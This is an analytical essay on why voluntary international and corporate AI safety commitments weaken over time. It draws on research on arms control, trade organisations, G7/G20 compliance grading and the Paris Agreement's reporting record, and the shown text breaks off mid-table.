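# Predictors of decay in voluntary international commitments on AI safety

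## What voluntary commitments are and how they decay

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that no court or regulator can enforce. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made many such promises about AI safety, including summit declarations, pledges to test models before release, and published policies on limiting severe risks from the most capable systems. They have little reason to keep these promises beyond their own interests and reputations. Some features of a promise's design might still help predict whether it lasts. Scholars of international cooperation have debated a similar question since the early 1990s, mostly using evidence from arms control, trade, whaling and pollution.

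Voluntary commitments are a form of soft law, which includes norms, codes, declarations and pledges that set expectations without legal force. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, counted 634 soft-law programs on AI published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them in the last three years of that period. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Abbott and Snidal's account of soft law, which Koremenos (2011) summarises, combines weaker obligations, less precise wording and less delegation to outside bodies, but a commitment need not have all three. A pledge with no legal force can still name a percentage and a date, so an outsider can tell whether its maker kept it.

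### Why states and companies choose them

Voluntary commitments appeal to states largely because they are quick and easy to make. Charles Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) argues that by avoiding treaties, states skip the political obstacles of ratification, reach agreement quickly and quietly, and stay free to modify or renounce the deal later. Informal deals are less credible, however, because a treaty stakes national reputation on performance more visibly. Abbott and Faude's *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance* finds similar advantages in informal organizations, networks of officials and public–private partnerships, which are on average easier to create, run, change and leave than treaty bodies. Easy exit is therefore part of the arrangement from the start. E-International Relations' *Low-Cost Institutions* adds that such bodies cannot adopt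 binding rules or strong monitoring, so they are poorly suited to problems in which members have a strong incentive to cheat. Competition to release AI models before a rival is arguably such a problem.

Accounts differ on why states choose informal bodies. Vabulas (2011) holds that states turn to them when they need flexibility, speed, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, instead attributes the choice to officials in powerful states who want to keep their autonomy and politicians who want to outflank opponents at home. If Roger is right, some informal commitments are fragile regardless of their wording, because the outflanked opponents may win the next election.

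*Soft law 2.0*, which draws on the same database of 634 programs, lists companies' reasons for taking part as reputation, access to things like insurance or grant funding, and the wish to avoid inflexible legislation. Video game publishers, for example, created their rating system to keep government out. A company that joined to head off a law has less reason to stay once the law looks unlikely.

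### Four forms of decay

Decay is the weakening of a commitment over time, and it takes at least four forms. Exit is the easiest to notice because when a member leaves, such as a bank resigning from a climate alliance, its name comes off the membership list.

The same count misses dormancy, which is when an arrangement still formally exists but no longer does its work. A working group might have forty members and a website but not have met in three years. Some scholars call such bodies "zombies". Dormancy can be judged by output, meaning meetings held, documents issued and money spent.

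Non-compliance can spread even while membership is stable and meetings are busy. For example, a state that promised a yearly report may file nothing. Detecting non-compliance requires comparing what states do with the text of what they promised.

Dilution weakens the text of a commitment. For example, a company that promised to stop training any model that fails a safety test might revise its policy to say that it will "consider" stopping. This change can be detected only by comparing successive versions of the policy. A compliance score taken after the revision will probably improve, because the new promise is easier to keep. Similarly, a study that tracks only withdrawals will underestimate decay in any arrangement whose members prefer to stay and do nothing.

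### Survival, compliance and effect

Whether a commitment survives, whether its members comply and whether it changes what they do are separate questions. Whaling is the standard illustration. According to Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, members of the whaling convention complied fully with its quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, explains why keeping them was so easy: for most of the regime's history the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. (Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, so even the record of compliance was worse than it looked.)

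Raustiala defines compliance as conformity between behaviour and a rule, and effectiveness as the observable, desired change in behaviour that the rule induces. Compliance can be accidental. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their pollution fell and they met many environmental targets without trying. A rule can also be effective without full compliance. Los Angeles struggled for decades to meet the ozone limits of the US Clean Air Act, but the number of days it exceeded them fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999. Other causes may have contributed, but few people would say the law had no effect.

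Any claim about a voluntary commitment's effect rests on a guess about what would have happened without it. Natural experiments occasionally help. When Montana temporarily replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months. Apparently, the limit had restrained a small minority, while most drivers had been choosing their speed for other reasons. A safety pledge might likewise constrain only the one or two signatories that would otherwise have skipped the promised tests.

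### Four suspected predictors

Institutionalization is the degree to which a commitment has a standing body, staff, budget, rules and scheduled meetings. Staff can keep an agenda alive after the ministers who launched it have moved on, because it is their job to schedule meetings and follow up on late reports. Chayes and Chayes observe that a strong secretariat can press members to comply, as at the International Monetary Fund. They also cite the trade lawyer Robert Hudec on the early years of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, when meetings resembled a reunion of its drafters, who would have found violations personally embarrassing. That loyalty fades as people change jobs, which is presumably when a permanent staff begins to matter. Yet Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under autonomy*, find that bodies such as the G20, with recurrent meetings but no treaty or permanent secretariat,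 are "remarkably durable", so regular meetings may matter more than staff.

Verification means that someone other than the promiser checks whether the promise was kept. Chayes and Chayes, quoted in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), hold that likely discovery deters cheating with or without sanctions, because it lowers the expected gain. Downs and colleagues disagree, arguing that detection matters almost entirely through the reaction it provokes. Their example is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics inhibited its response to the ones it knew about or suspected.

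Periodic reporting is weaker because members describe their own performance. At each deadline, someone in each government or company has to reread the promise and write down what has happened since. Raustiala finds that collective review of the reports also gives some reassurance to members who will comply only if others do, gives domestic supporters arguments to use, and shows everyone which measures work. But members can lie in their reports, as the Soviet Union did about its whaling, or fail to report at all.

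Participation churn is the movement of members into and out of a commitment. Exits matter because of what the remaining members infer from them. Chayes and Chayes suspect that a regime might collapse once defections reach a critical mass or a major player commits an especially flagrant breach, but they do not think collapse is inevitable. Following the economist Mancur Olson, they point out that members whose own benefits exceed their own costs will carry on whatever the others do. The number of departures may therefore predict less than who leaves and why the others joined. New members can also weaken a commitment if drafters lower its demands to suit the least capable of them.

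### The managerial and enforcement theories

Two rival accounts of why anyone keeps an international promise underlie these mechanisms. Chayes and Chayes are the leading proponents of the managerial view, which assumes that states generally tend to comply. They call this an assumption that no statistics could prove, but give three reasons for it. Governments save effort by following an established rule instead of repeatedly recalculating their interests. They helped write the rule, so it already reflects those interests to some degree. And they feel obliged to obey treaties. Only the last reason depends on legal force, so the argument is weaker for voluntary promises but still partly applies.

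On this view, most breaches come from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption as required. Most of the rest were developing countries that could not report without technical help. The remedies are therefore to settle disputes over meaning better, provide money and expertise, increase transparency, and keep persuading states to comply.

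The managerial theorists' best example of persuasion is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required such radars to be on a country's periphery, and this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. After years of argument, the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. But the United States had also tied future arms agreements to the outcome, so pressure explains the episode about as well as persuasion does.

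Downs and colleagues defend the enforcement view. They accept that states generally comply with their agreements but dispute what this means. For them, the important variable is depth, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements offer larger gains from cheating, so they need stronger punishments to hold.

They work this out in a model of two countries that would each set a tariff of 100% if left alone. In the usual notation for such games, let *C* be what a country earns in a period when both keep the deal, *D* what it earns in the period when it cheats, and *N* what it earns in each period of punishment, when both have gone back to high tariffs. Cheating does not pay so long as

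*D* − *C* ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)(*C* − *N*),

where *T* is the number of punishment periods and δ is the value today of one unit of gain next period. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. Two periods of punishment then make the first bracket about 1.85, and an endless punishment makes it 19. In their model two periods are enough to hold a tariff cut of 5%. Because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, even endless punishment cannot hold a cut deeper than 37.19%.

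Their historical evidence is suggestive but mixed. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement, would have let total nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, deeper commitments came with the stronger penalties of the World Trade Organization. START, however, counts against their thesis because it cut strategic warheads by 40% with no provision for enforcement. They reply that the baseline for judging START was the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. This is reasonable, but it makes their thesis harder to refute.

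### The selection problem

Enforcement theorists warn that because states choose their own promises, a high rate of compliance may only mean that they avoided the difficult ones. In their example, a school board member counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with 75% fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the under-rehearsed orchestras have switched to easier music.

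A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose ten AI companies pledge to run an in-house safety test before each release, with no outside check, and nine already run the test. Ten companies also pledge to delay each release by 60 days for outside testing, which none would otherwise do. They accept an inspector because they do not trust one another, and no company signs a delay pledge without an inspector.

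| Pledge | Inspector | Signers | Keep it | Compliance | Companies that change their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house test | No | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 60-day delay | Yes | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6 |
| 60-day delay | No | 0 | – | – | – |

The inspected delay changed the behaviour of six companies and the uninspected pledge changed that of one, even though the uninspected pledge had the higher compliance rate. A researcher who compared only compliance rates would wrongly conclude that inspection makes companies less reliable. Measuring the effect of inspection itself would require comparing the delay with and without it, and the version without inspection never existed. If ten companies had signed that version and two had kept it, inspection would account for four of the six changes. Survival rates are biased in the same way, because companies have little reason to leave a pledge that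 requires nothing of them.

Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if situations that tempt states to cheat are rarer than game theorists suppose. Raustiala raises a different difficulty, which is that governments worried about breaking the law write easy laws, so a promise without legal force may commit them to more. States around the North Sea accepted far more ambitious pollution cuts in non-binding agreements than in binding ones. Several European states made a non-binding promise to cut nitrogen oxides by 30% when the binding protocol required only a freeze, and they probably cut more than they would have without the promise. Raustiala concedes that this evidence is not robust and depends on counterfactuals. The non-binding promises seem to have worked best alongside regular reviews.

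Oil tankers provide a rare case in which selection cannot easily explain the result. Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil a captain could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could observe it, and there were constant complaints about compliance. The new rules required separate ballast tanks on new ships. Compliance rose to nearly 100% even though this cost owners much more, so shallowness cannot fully explain it. Port authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and they gained the power to detain ships without them, though they seldom used it. Raustiala gives more weight to the classification societies, private bodies that certify ships, because an owner could not get the necessary insurance without proper certification.

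## What large studies find about survival and compliance

Political scientists have compiled records of hundreds of international bodies, some going back to 1815, to learn what cases like the oil tankers cannot show: how often commitments fail and what the lasting ones have in common. Nearly all of these bodies are formal organizations with an office and staff, so the results apply only indirectly to a summit pledge. The results mostly concern survival, because it is easier to tell whether an organization still exists than whether its members keep their promises. The main figures on compliance come from researchers at the University of Toronto who grade how well G7 and G20 members keep their promises.

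### How many organizations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist. Most theories of cooperation had predicted that more would last, on the grounds that organizations are expensive to create and become more useful as members get used to them.

Her count includes organizations that merged with another or gave way to a successor. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, counted these outcomes separately in a sample of 150 organizations. By 2014, 36 had died outright, successors had replaced 16 (as the World Trade Organization replaced the GATT), and other organizations had absorbed 9. The outright deaths make up 24% of the sample, and all three outcomes together make up 41%, close to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figure.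 Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, also exclude mergers and successions and count 136 deaths among 532 organizations, or about a quarter. Anyone counting dead AI declarations would have to decide whether to include those superseded by a new text. In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, counting the 16 successions as deaths would raise the death rate from 24% to about 35%.

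None of these counts measures dormancy. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure it in 70 organizations that aimed at free trade among their members, between 1948 and 2013. For each year, she checked a standard yearbook to see whether the organization was still active, and compared trade among its members with the level predicted by their economies, distance, language and colonial history. She counted an organization as alive if it met at least once and reached the predicted level of trade, as a "zombie" if it kept operating but trade fell short, and as dead if the yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

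These shares appear to count years of organizational life, because an organization can move between categories. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade bloc, moved into the zombie category in 1994, when its heads of state stopped meeting, and back to alive in 2013. The low death rate therefore cannot be compared with the 24% or 39% above.

Trade is also a rough measure. States belong to several overlapping agreements, so a bloc can get credit for trade it did nothing to produce. A bloc with a busy secretariat can also be rated a zombie if its members' trade lags for reasons it cannot control. Still, Gray's ratings agree closely with three earlier sets of scores for the same kind of organization, which suggests that she is measuring something real.

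Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, replaces the trade test with one that could apply to almost any institution. An analyst counts the institution's meetings and outputs and compares both with its recent past. If both hold steady or grow, the institution's state is "life". If meetings continue while outputs fall, or both stay flat at a low level, it is "stagnation". New kinds of output indicate "change", even if meetings become rarer, and a sustained fall in both is "decline". Comparing an institution with its own past avoids mistaking infrequent meetings for decay. For example, a forum that has always met every two years is not declining just because it did not meet this year.

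Gray illustrates this framework with cases but does not test whether it predicts anything. The cases do show why stagnation is hard to interpret. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States set up in 1948 to help run the Marshall Plan, lost its main purpose in the 1950s when the money ran out. Its members tried and failed to negotiate a European free trade area, but they kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned the organisation into the OECD. A dormant body can be worth keeping because it preserves legal authority and working relationships at little cost.

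Gray's "change" category can also hide dilution. The Association of Caribbean States began in 1994 with plans for regional economic integration but later dropped them for cooperation on matters like tourism, transport and disaster management. Gray correctly counts this as adaptation, but a member that had joined for integration might reasonably call it a broken promise. She states that her categories do not measure whether a body is doing its job well.

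### Staff, age and size

Gray attributes the difference between living bodies and zombies to the secretariat. Able staff with some independence can keep governments talking, compile statistics, and follow up on what members agreed. She could not observe ability directly, so she used US State Department hardship pay for postings in the secretariat's city, compared with other secretariat cities in the region. The supplement is zero in Brussels, 25% in Jakarta and 50% in Freetown. She measured independence on an existing scale from 0 (no supranational institutions) to 5 (such institutions take the main decisions in practice).

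An organization's independence and the attractiveness of its city both predicted its vitality. When Gray compared each category with the other two combined, low independence predicted which organizations were dead but not which were zombies. An unattractive city predicted which were zombies but did not reliably predict which were dead. Weak staff may lead to dormancy more often than to death. This part of the study covers only 562 organization-years because the pay data begin in 1997.

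One objection is that governments might put an organization in an unattractive city because they already expect little of it. Gray's best counterexample is CARICOM, the Caribbean Community. Its members chose Georgetown, Guyana, to honour the country's prime minister, when Guyana was about as prosperous as its neighbours. Guyana later became more violent and much poorer relative to them, and by 2012 a commissioned report found that the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts and that younger staff left once the job had improved their CVs. Gray also controls for how similarly members vote at the UN. But hardship pay reflects poverty and crime in the host country, which might impede cooperation in other ways, so it does not measure staff quality alone.

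In Gray's fullest model, more ambitious organizations were more likely to die, with ambition measured on a scale from free trade area to monetary union. This is consistent with shallow promises surviving because they are easy to keep. It also means that a long-lived AI pledge is not necessarily well designed.

Debre and Dijkstra looked at the number of staff rather than their quality, and found it to be the clearest predictor of whether an organization died. They drew the line between small and large organizations at 50 permanent staff, roughly the median. Their coefficients imply that, other things equal, a large organization's risk of death has been about a ninth of a small one's since 1945, and a little under a quarter over the whole period since 1815. Only four large organizations in the sample died. The League of Nations fell to the Second World War, the Rhineland Commission to German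 rearmament, and the Soviet bloc's economic council to the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is the closest to AI. It closed because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO was competing with it.

Staff might keep an organization going by raising money, brokering compromises between members, or finding it new work. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, for example, the agency's staff campaigned for other governments to pay more, and the agency continued operating. Strange, a political economist whom Debre and Dijkstra cite, suspected that officials fight for their organization's survival to protect their generous pensions.

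The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the coefficients. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of those with missing numbers had failed. They coded an organization as small if they found no sign in the literature of a sizable bureaucracy, so an obscure defunct organization could be classed as small partly because it left few records. Governments also give more staff to organizations they value and would keep anyway, and Debre and Dijkstra leave open which way the causation runs. They did check whether organizations shrink before they die, and found that most stay either above or below the 50-person threshold throughout their existence.

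They measured legal features separately, using an index that included arbitration and the power to enforce decisions. Organizations that scored higher were much less likely to be replaced by a successor, but not clearly less likely to die. If this is right, institutionalization is not a single predictor, because governments that have built elaborate rules are reluctant to build them again elsewhere, but the rules do not save an organization whose purpose those governments no longer share.

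Debre and Dijkstra found that flexibility in an organization's founding treaty had no effect on whether it died or was replaced. Their measure of flexibility combined exit clauses, imprecise mandates, provisions for amendment or expiry, and majority voting, all of which they had expected to help an organization absorb shocks. Majority voting was a partial exception, because organizations that used it were at higher risk in their first decade or so and at lower risk afterwards. This evidence does not suggest that AI commitments will last longer if they are vague and easy to revise. People often defend such commitments on the grounds that they can adapt to a fast-moving technology, and that may still be a good reason to write them that way.

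Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up study, *What kills international organisations?* (2020), finds that young organizations with few members are the most likely to die, especially in a crisis. The risk is highest in the first 30 years and levels off at around 50. Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of organizations under ten years old died, compared with an average of 27%. In the calmer years from 1968 to 1978, 15% of organizations with fewer than ten members died, and none with more than 20 did. Technical bodies, such as those that set postal or measurement standards, generally outlived security and trade organizations.

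Age and size may not themselves help organizations survive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni acknowledges that useful organizations attract members, and old organizations are by definition those that survived their early years. Even so, every international AI safety commitment made since 2023 is still at the age when international organizations fail most often.

She also names weak central structure as a risk, but her statistics give this little support. She scored each organization from 0 to 3 according to whether it offered dispute resolution, monitoring and enforcement. The organizations that died had slightly higher scores than the survivors in the war period (0.6 against 0.4) and slightly lower scores in the calmer period, and she found no significant effect in either. Her better evidence is the European Commission for the Danube, which could collect tolls and borrow money. When war brought it close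 to bankruptcy in 1866, it raised funds by issuing bonds against the tolls. Those powers did not prevent Germany from declaring the commission dissolved in 1940.

### When members leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that, on average, an organization was no more likely to die in the year after a member announced that it would leave. Neither the number of states leaving nor their share of the membership made a statistically clear difference. Only 7% of deaths came after any withdrawal, and in 40% of cases the departing state later rejoined. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that states usually leave because they disagree with the other members, so those who remain are often more united than before.

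The result for mass departures is the least certain. In an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, the same two scholars found that an organization's risk of death was about three times as high when a third of its members left. Before publication, they removed two small organizations that died by definition when members left, because an organization needs at least three member states to count. One was CENTO, a Cold War alliance that was the draft's most extreme case, with 75% of its members leaving. Removing it probably explains part of the change in the result. Departures by more than 30% of members are so rare that the published estimate is very imprecise, so it does not show that mass exits are harmless.

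Which member leaves matters more. After a founding member left, the estimated risk that the organization would die was about five times as high. A departing founder takes some of the organization's legitimacy and institutional memory with it, though its exit may also result from problems the organization already had. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, declined to sign its new agreement in 1982, and the council died in 1990. By then new technology had reduced demand for tin and producers outside the council were flooding the market, so the council would probably have failed even if both countries had stayed.

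The exit of economically powerful states had the opposite effect. Of the 51 organizations that lost one, 44 survived and five died. The results were similar in the draft, which looked at regional hegemons such as Brazil, Germany and China. In both versions, the estimated risk of death after such an exit is practically zero, probably only because no organization in the data died in the following year. This suggests that losing a powerful member is rarely fatal in the short run, but it doesn't show that the loss is good for an organization.

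The cases suggest why. Some powerful states leave to force changes and return once they get them, as the United States did with UNESCO between 1983 and 2003. Sometimes the remaining members make up for the loss. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in the mid-1990s, the agency lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. A departure may also help the remaining members if the state that left was obstructing them.

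Organizations that depend on one member's market share are more vulnerable if that member leaves. Australia produced about 30% of the world's bauxite when it announced its exit from the International Bauxite Association in 1991, and the association later dissolved. A pledge to limit the most dangerous AI systems could be similarly vulnerable if one country or company accounts for much of frontier AI development. Such a pledge has no budget to lose when a major member leaves, but it also has no staff to organize a response.

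### From formal organizations to voluntary pledges

These samples largely exclude voluntary pledges by design. To enter the main dataset, an organization needs at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and a plenary meeting at least once every ten years. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni limits the study to formal bodies because their deaths are easier to date and because, in theory, they should last longer than informal ones. If the theory is right, the 39% death rate probably understates how often pledges fail.

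Formal termination may be the wrong thing to look for, however. Gray points out that a bare agreement has no running costs, so its members have less reason to abolish it than an organization that charges them every year. Neglected pledges will probably become dormant and stay that way, still listed on a government website with all their original signatories. Gray's 2018 criteria do not cover agreements that never had a secretariat, but her newer count of meetings and outputs could be adapted to them.

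The two groups overlap somewhat. Debre and Dijkstra's sample includes the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 13 staff and through which 42 states coordinate their controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology without a binding treaty. The findings about who leaves and about staff size plausibly extend to arrangements like this, because the mechanisms behind them do not need legal force. The findings about arbitration and enforcement powers have little application to a pledge that has neither. A large staff cannot be indispensable, because the G20, which Vabulas and Snidal found to be durable, has no permanent secretariat.

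Public–private partnerships are a closer match, since companies and campaign groups join them voluntarily alongside governments. Pattberg and colleagues (2012) reviewed about 340 partnerships for sustainable development, of the kind the UN promoted at its 2002 Johannesburg summit. More than 60% were inactive, had no measurable output, or were doing something unrelated to their stated aims. This record is worse than that of Gray's trade organizations, though the measures differ too much for a direct comparison. The figure combines partnerships that never started, ones that stopped, and ones that found other work, and only those that stopped have decayed in the ordinary sense. The others suggest that many voluntary initiatives are weakest at the beginning, when announcing them brings publicity and nobody has yet had to pay for anything.

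For AI itself, the broadest inventory is Gutierrez and Marchant's database of 634 soft-law programs, most of which disclosed no enforcement mechanism. Some may have had one without mentioning it, and a program with a mechanism on paper may never use it. The database covers what organizations published up to 2019, but not what happened to the programs afterward. It can therefore show how rarely organizations planned for enforcement, but not whether the programs that did fared better. Finding out would require checking which of the 634 still had an owner, a budget or a recent document.

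### Compliance with G7 and G20 promises

The G7 and G20 are informal bodies whose leaders issue long lists of legally non-binding promises at each summit. The Toronto researchers select some of these promises and grade every member on each: +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. They then convert the average to a percentage, so a group in which everyone complied partially would score 50%. The grades measure whether a government's actions match the promise, usually about a year later, so a government that would have acted anyway still gets full marks.

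Kirton and Rapson used these grades to test which features of a G20 promise predict compliance. They had 5,407 assessments of 277 commitments, which is close to one for every member on every commitment. Their regression estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant:

| Feature of the promise | Estimated change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Strongly binding language | +12.3 points |
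| A ministerial meeting on the subject | +4.4 points |
| A specific date | −15.1 points |

Strongly binding language here means firm political wording, such as "we commit to" rather than "we will consider". On the 100-point scale, moving from partial to full compliance raises a member's score by 50 points. An average gain of 12.3 points is therefore equivalent to about five of the twenty members each moving up one grade. If the effects simply add up, a promise with firm wording and a date would score 2.8 points lower than one with neither, but adding a ministerial meeting would make it score 1.6 points higher.

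The full model explains only about 7% of the variation in compliance. Even if the average effects are accurate, knowing all these features of a commitment would only slightly improve predictions of compliance. Domestic politics, cost and the identity of the member presumably account for much of the rest. The evidence on wording and dates also comes from 277 commitments, not 5,407 independent observations, because these features are the same for every member.

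The result for ministerial meetings fits the idea that regular attention helps sustain commitments, but the effect is modest and could easily reflect existing interest, because governments hold ministerial meetings on subjects they already care about. The same applies to firm wording, since leaders may be more willing to use it for things they have already decided to do.

The penalty for a specific date is harder to square with common sense, and with other research. Kirton and Cormier (2015) associate timetables with higher compliance. One possible explanation for the conflict is that negotiators attach dates mainly to difficult promises. Suppose that a date always helps, raising compliance from 50% to 60% on hard promises and from 85% to 90% on easy ones. If most dated promises are hard and most undated ones are easy, dates will still appear to do harm:

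| Hypothetical promises | Hard | Easy | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a date | 80, at 60% | 20, at 90% | 66% |
| 100 without a date | 20, at 50% | 80, at 85% | 78% |

A regression can correct for differences in difficulty only if it includes a good measure of them, which is hard to construct. A study would find the benefit if the promises it compared happened to be similar in difficulty, and the penalty if they varied.

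The way researchers grade compliance could produce the same pattern. Almost any activity can pass for partial compliance when a pledge has no deadline, whereas a missed date is plainly a failure. A promise due in three years may also look unfulfilled when researchers grade it after one. A timetable with several steps may help officials organize the work, while a single distant deadline lets them put it off. If dates mostly expose failures that would have happened anyway, removing them from AI pledges would raise compliance scores but make the pledges worse.

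Scores for successive summits need similar care because each covers a different set of promises. The G7's compliance score published in June 2026 was 80%, after earlier scores of 92% and 96%. The drop may partly reflect decay, but a summit with more demanding promises will tend to score lower even if governments try just as hard.

The score also does not measure compliance on AI safety. It covers the summit held at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, where the leaders' AI statement dealt mostly with using AI in public services, helping small businesses adopt it, and meeting its demand for energy. A government could comply with the whole statement without making any AI system safer. The G7's main text on the safety of advanced systems, the Hiroshima code of conduct, is addressed to companies, which these grades do not cover.

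## The Paris Agreement: voluntary targets with compulsory reporting

The G7 and G20 rely on outside researchers to check their promises. The Paris Agreement, the climate treaty adopted in December 2015, instead requires its members to report on themselves on a fixed schedule. It is the largest trial so far of pledge and review, in which each member sets its own target and all members review the results together. Members are legally required to set targets and report, but they choose how much to promise, and no court can enforce their targets. Researchers can therefore examine separately whether governments kept setting targets and reporting, and whether they cut their emissions.

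### How the agreement works

Negotiators chose this design after the disappointing 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which gave rich countries binding targets and a penalty for missing them. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave, when its emissions were well above its target. China and India had no binding targets. Negotiators gave up binding targets to get all the large emitters into one agreement.

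Each member begins by writing a "nationally determined contribution", or NDC, which sets out its target. It may promise an absolute cut, a cut relative to expected growth, or a cut per unit of economic output, so some countries can keep their promises while their emissions rise. Every five years it must file a new NDC. Each target should go further than the last, but nobody has the authority to send back one that does not. New targets are due 9 to 12 months before the relevant annual summit, under a rule restated in UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers NDC synthesis report update*. (The UNFCCC is the 1992 climate convention to which the Paris Agreement belongs, and its secretariat goes by the same name.)

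Members must also submit a transparency report every two years, though small island states and the least developed countries may report when they choose. Each report covers the country's emissions, its progress towards its target, and any finance it has given or received. A team of experts reviews the report, points out gaps and recommends improvements, but may not judge whether the target is adequate. Other governments can then question the country in an open session.

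Every five years, governments conduct a "global stocktake", first completed in 2023, in which they add up all countries' efforts and compare the total with the treaty's temperature goal. It deliberately singles out no country. At the first stocktake, governments agreed, among other things, to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030 and to move away from fossil fuels. Each government was supposed to take this into account in its next target.

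A compliance committee of twelve experts, which the treaty describes as non-adversarial and non-punitive, can open a case when a country has failed to file a target or a mandatory report. It can talk to the government, suggest where to find help, and formally record that the document is missing. It cannot examine the contents of the targets and reports that countries do file.

A country can meet its legal duties under these rules and still miss its target. Suppose one country promises to cut its emissions by 30%, adopts policies aimed at doing so, achieves 10%, and reports this honestly and on time. A second country promises 10%, achieves 30%, and never files a report. The committee could open a case against the second country but not the first, even though the second cut its emissions by three times the percentage.

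### Who files, and when

Only 13 of the agreement's 195 parties had filed a new target by the deadline of 10 February 2025. By the end of September the number had reached 64, according to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), and those countries accounted for only about 30% of global emissions. The rush came around COP30, the November summit in Belém, Brazil. UNDP, the UN's development agency, counted 53 parties that filed during that month and 128 that had done so by the end of the year. (More than half of the 53 were the European Union and its member states, which file one target between them but count as 28 parties.)

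Governments apparently cared less about missing the official deadline than about arriving at a summit without a target. Still, over 50 parties that UNDP had expected to announce targets at the summit postponed them to 2026, for political and operational reasons.

Most of the parties that missed the deadline eventually filed. Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient', says UNFCCC* (2026) puts the total at 154 parties by the end of August 2026. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, gives a total of 167 by 18 November, 21 months after the deadline. That is about 86% of the parties still in the agreement.

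This lateness is probably not a sign of recent decay, because governments were also late in the previous round. Those targets were due in 2020, but it took about three years, until September 2023, for 180 parties to file new or updated ones (UNFCCC, *2023 NDC Synthesis Report*, 2023). The documents have also improved in some respects. Among the 64 parties that had filed by September 2025, 89% set economy-wide targets, up from 81% of the same parties in the previous round.

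The record is weaker for the transparency reports. The first were due at the end of 2024, and almost two years later 140 parties, about 72% of the total, had submitted theirs, according to the UNFCCC. Some of the countries that had not were allowed to report at their own discretion. Experts had reviewed 112 of the reports, and 80 parties had taken part in the questioning by other governments.

Reviewers have less to work with than even these numbers suggest. *India recorded world's largest absolute rise in emissions, finds UNEP* (Mongabay India, November 2025) reported that India and more than 100 other countries had not filed the detailed emissions tables that belong with the transparency reports. Without these tables, experts have trouble checking a country's account of its own progress.

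The compulsory part of the agreement works for most members, though slowly and incompletely. The committee cannot punish members, but this has not led to mass refusal. However, filing a document takes little effort, and a government that files may not have decided to do anything it wouldn't have done anyway.

### What the targets would achieve

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual "gap report" comparing what governments have promised with what the temperature goal requires. The 2026 edition concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to bring warming back below that level by 2100. Current targets would cut them by only 11–15%, even if every country met its own.

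The UNFCCC secretariat's total is a cut of 6% by 2035, against the roughly 60% needed for 1.5°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. This looks worse than UNEP's total, but the secretariat measures from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025, so the same target counts as a smaller cut. The cut UNEP says is needed is also smaller, partly because UNEP now accepts that warming will pass 1.5°C for a time.

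How much of the shortfall is due to broken promises? One way to find out is to compare projected warming under the policies governments actually have with projected warming if they meet their targets. IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), from a research institute that contributed to the gap report, gives UNEP's projections. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) provides an independent set:

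| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
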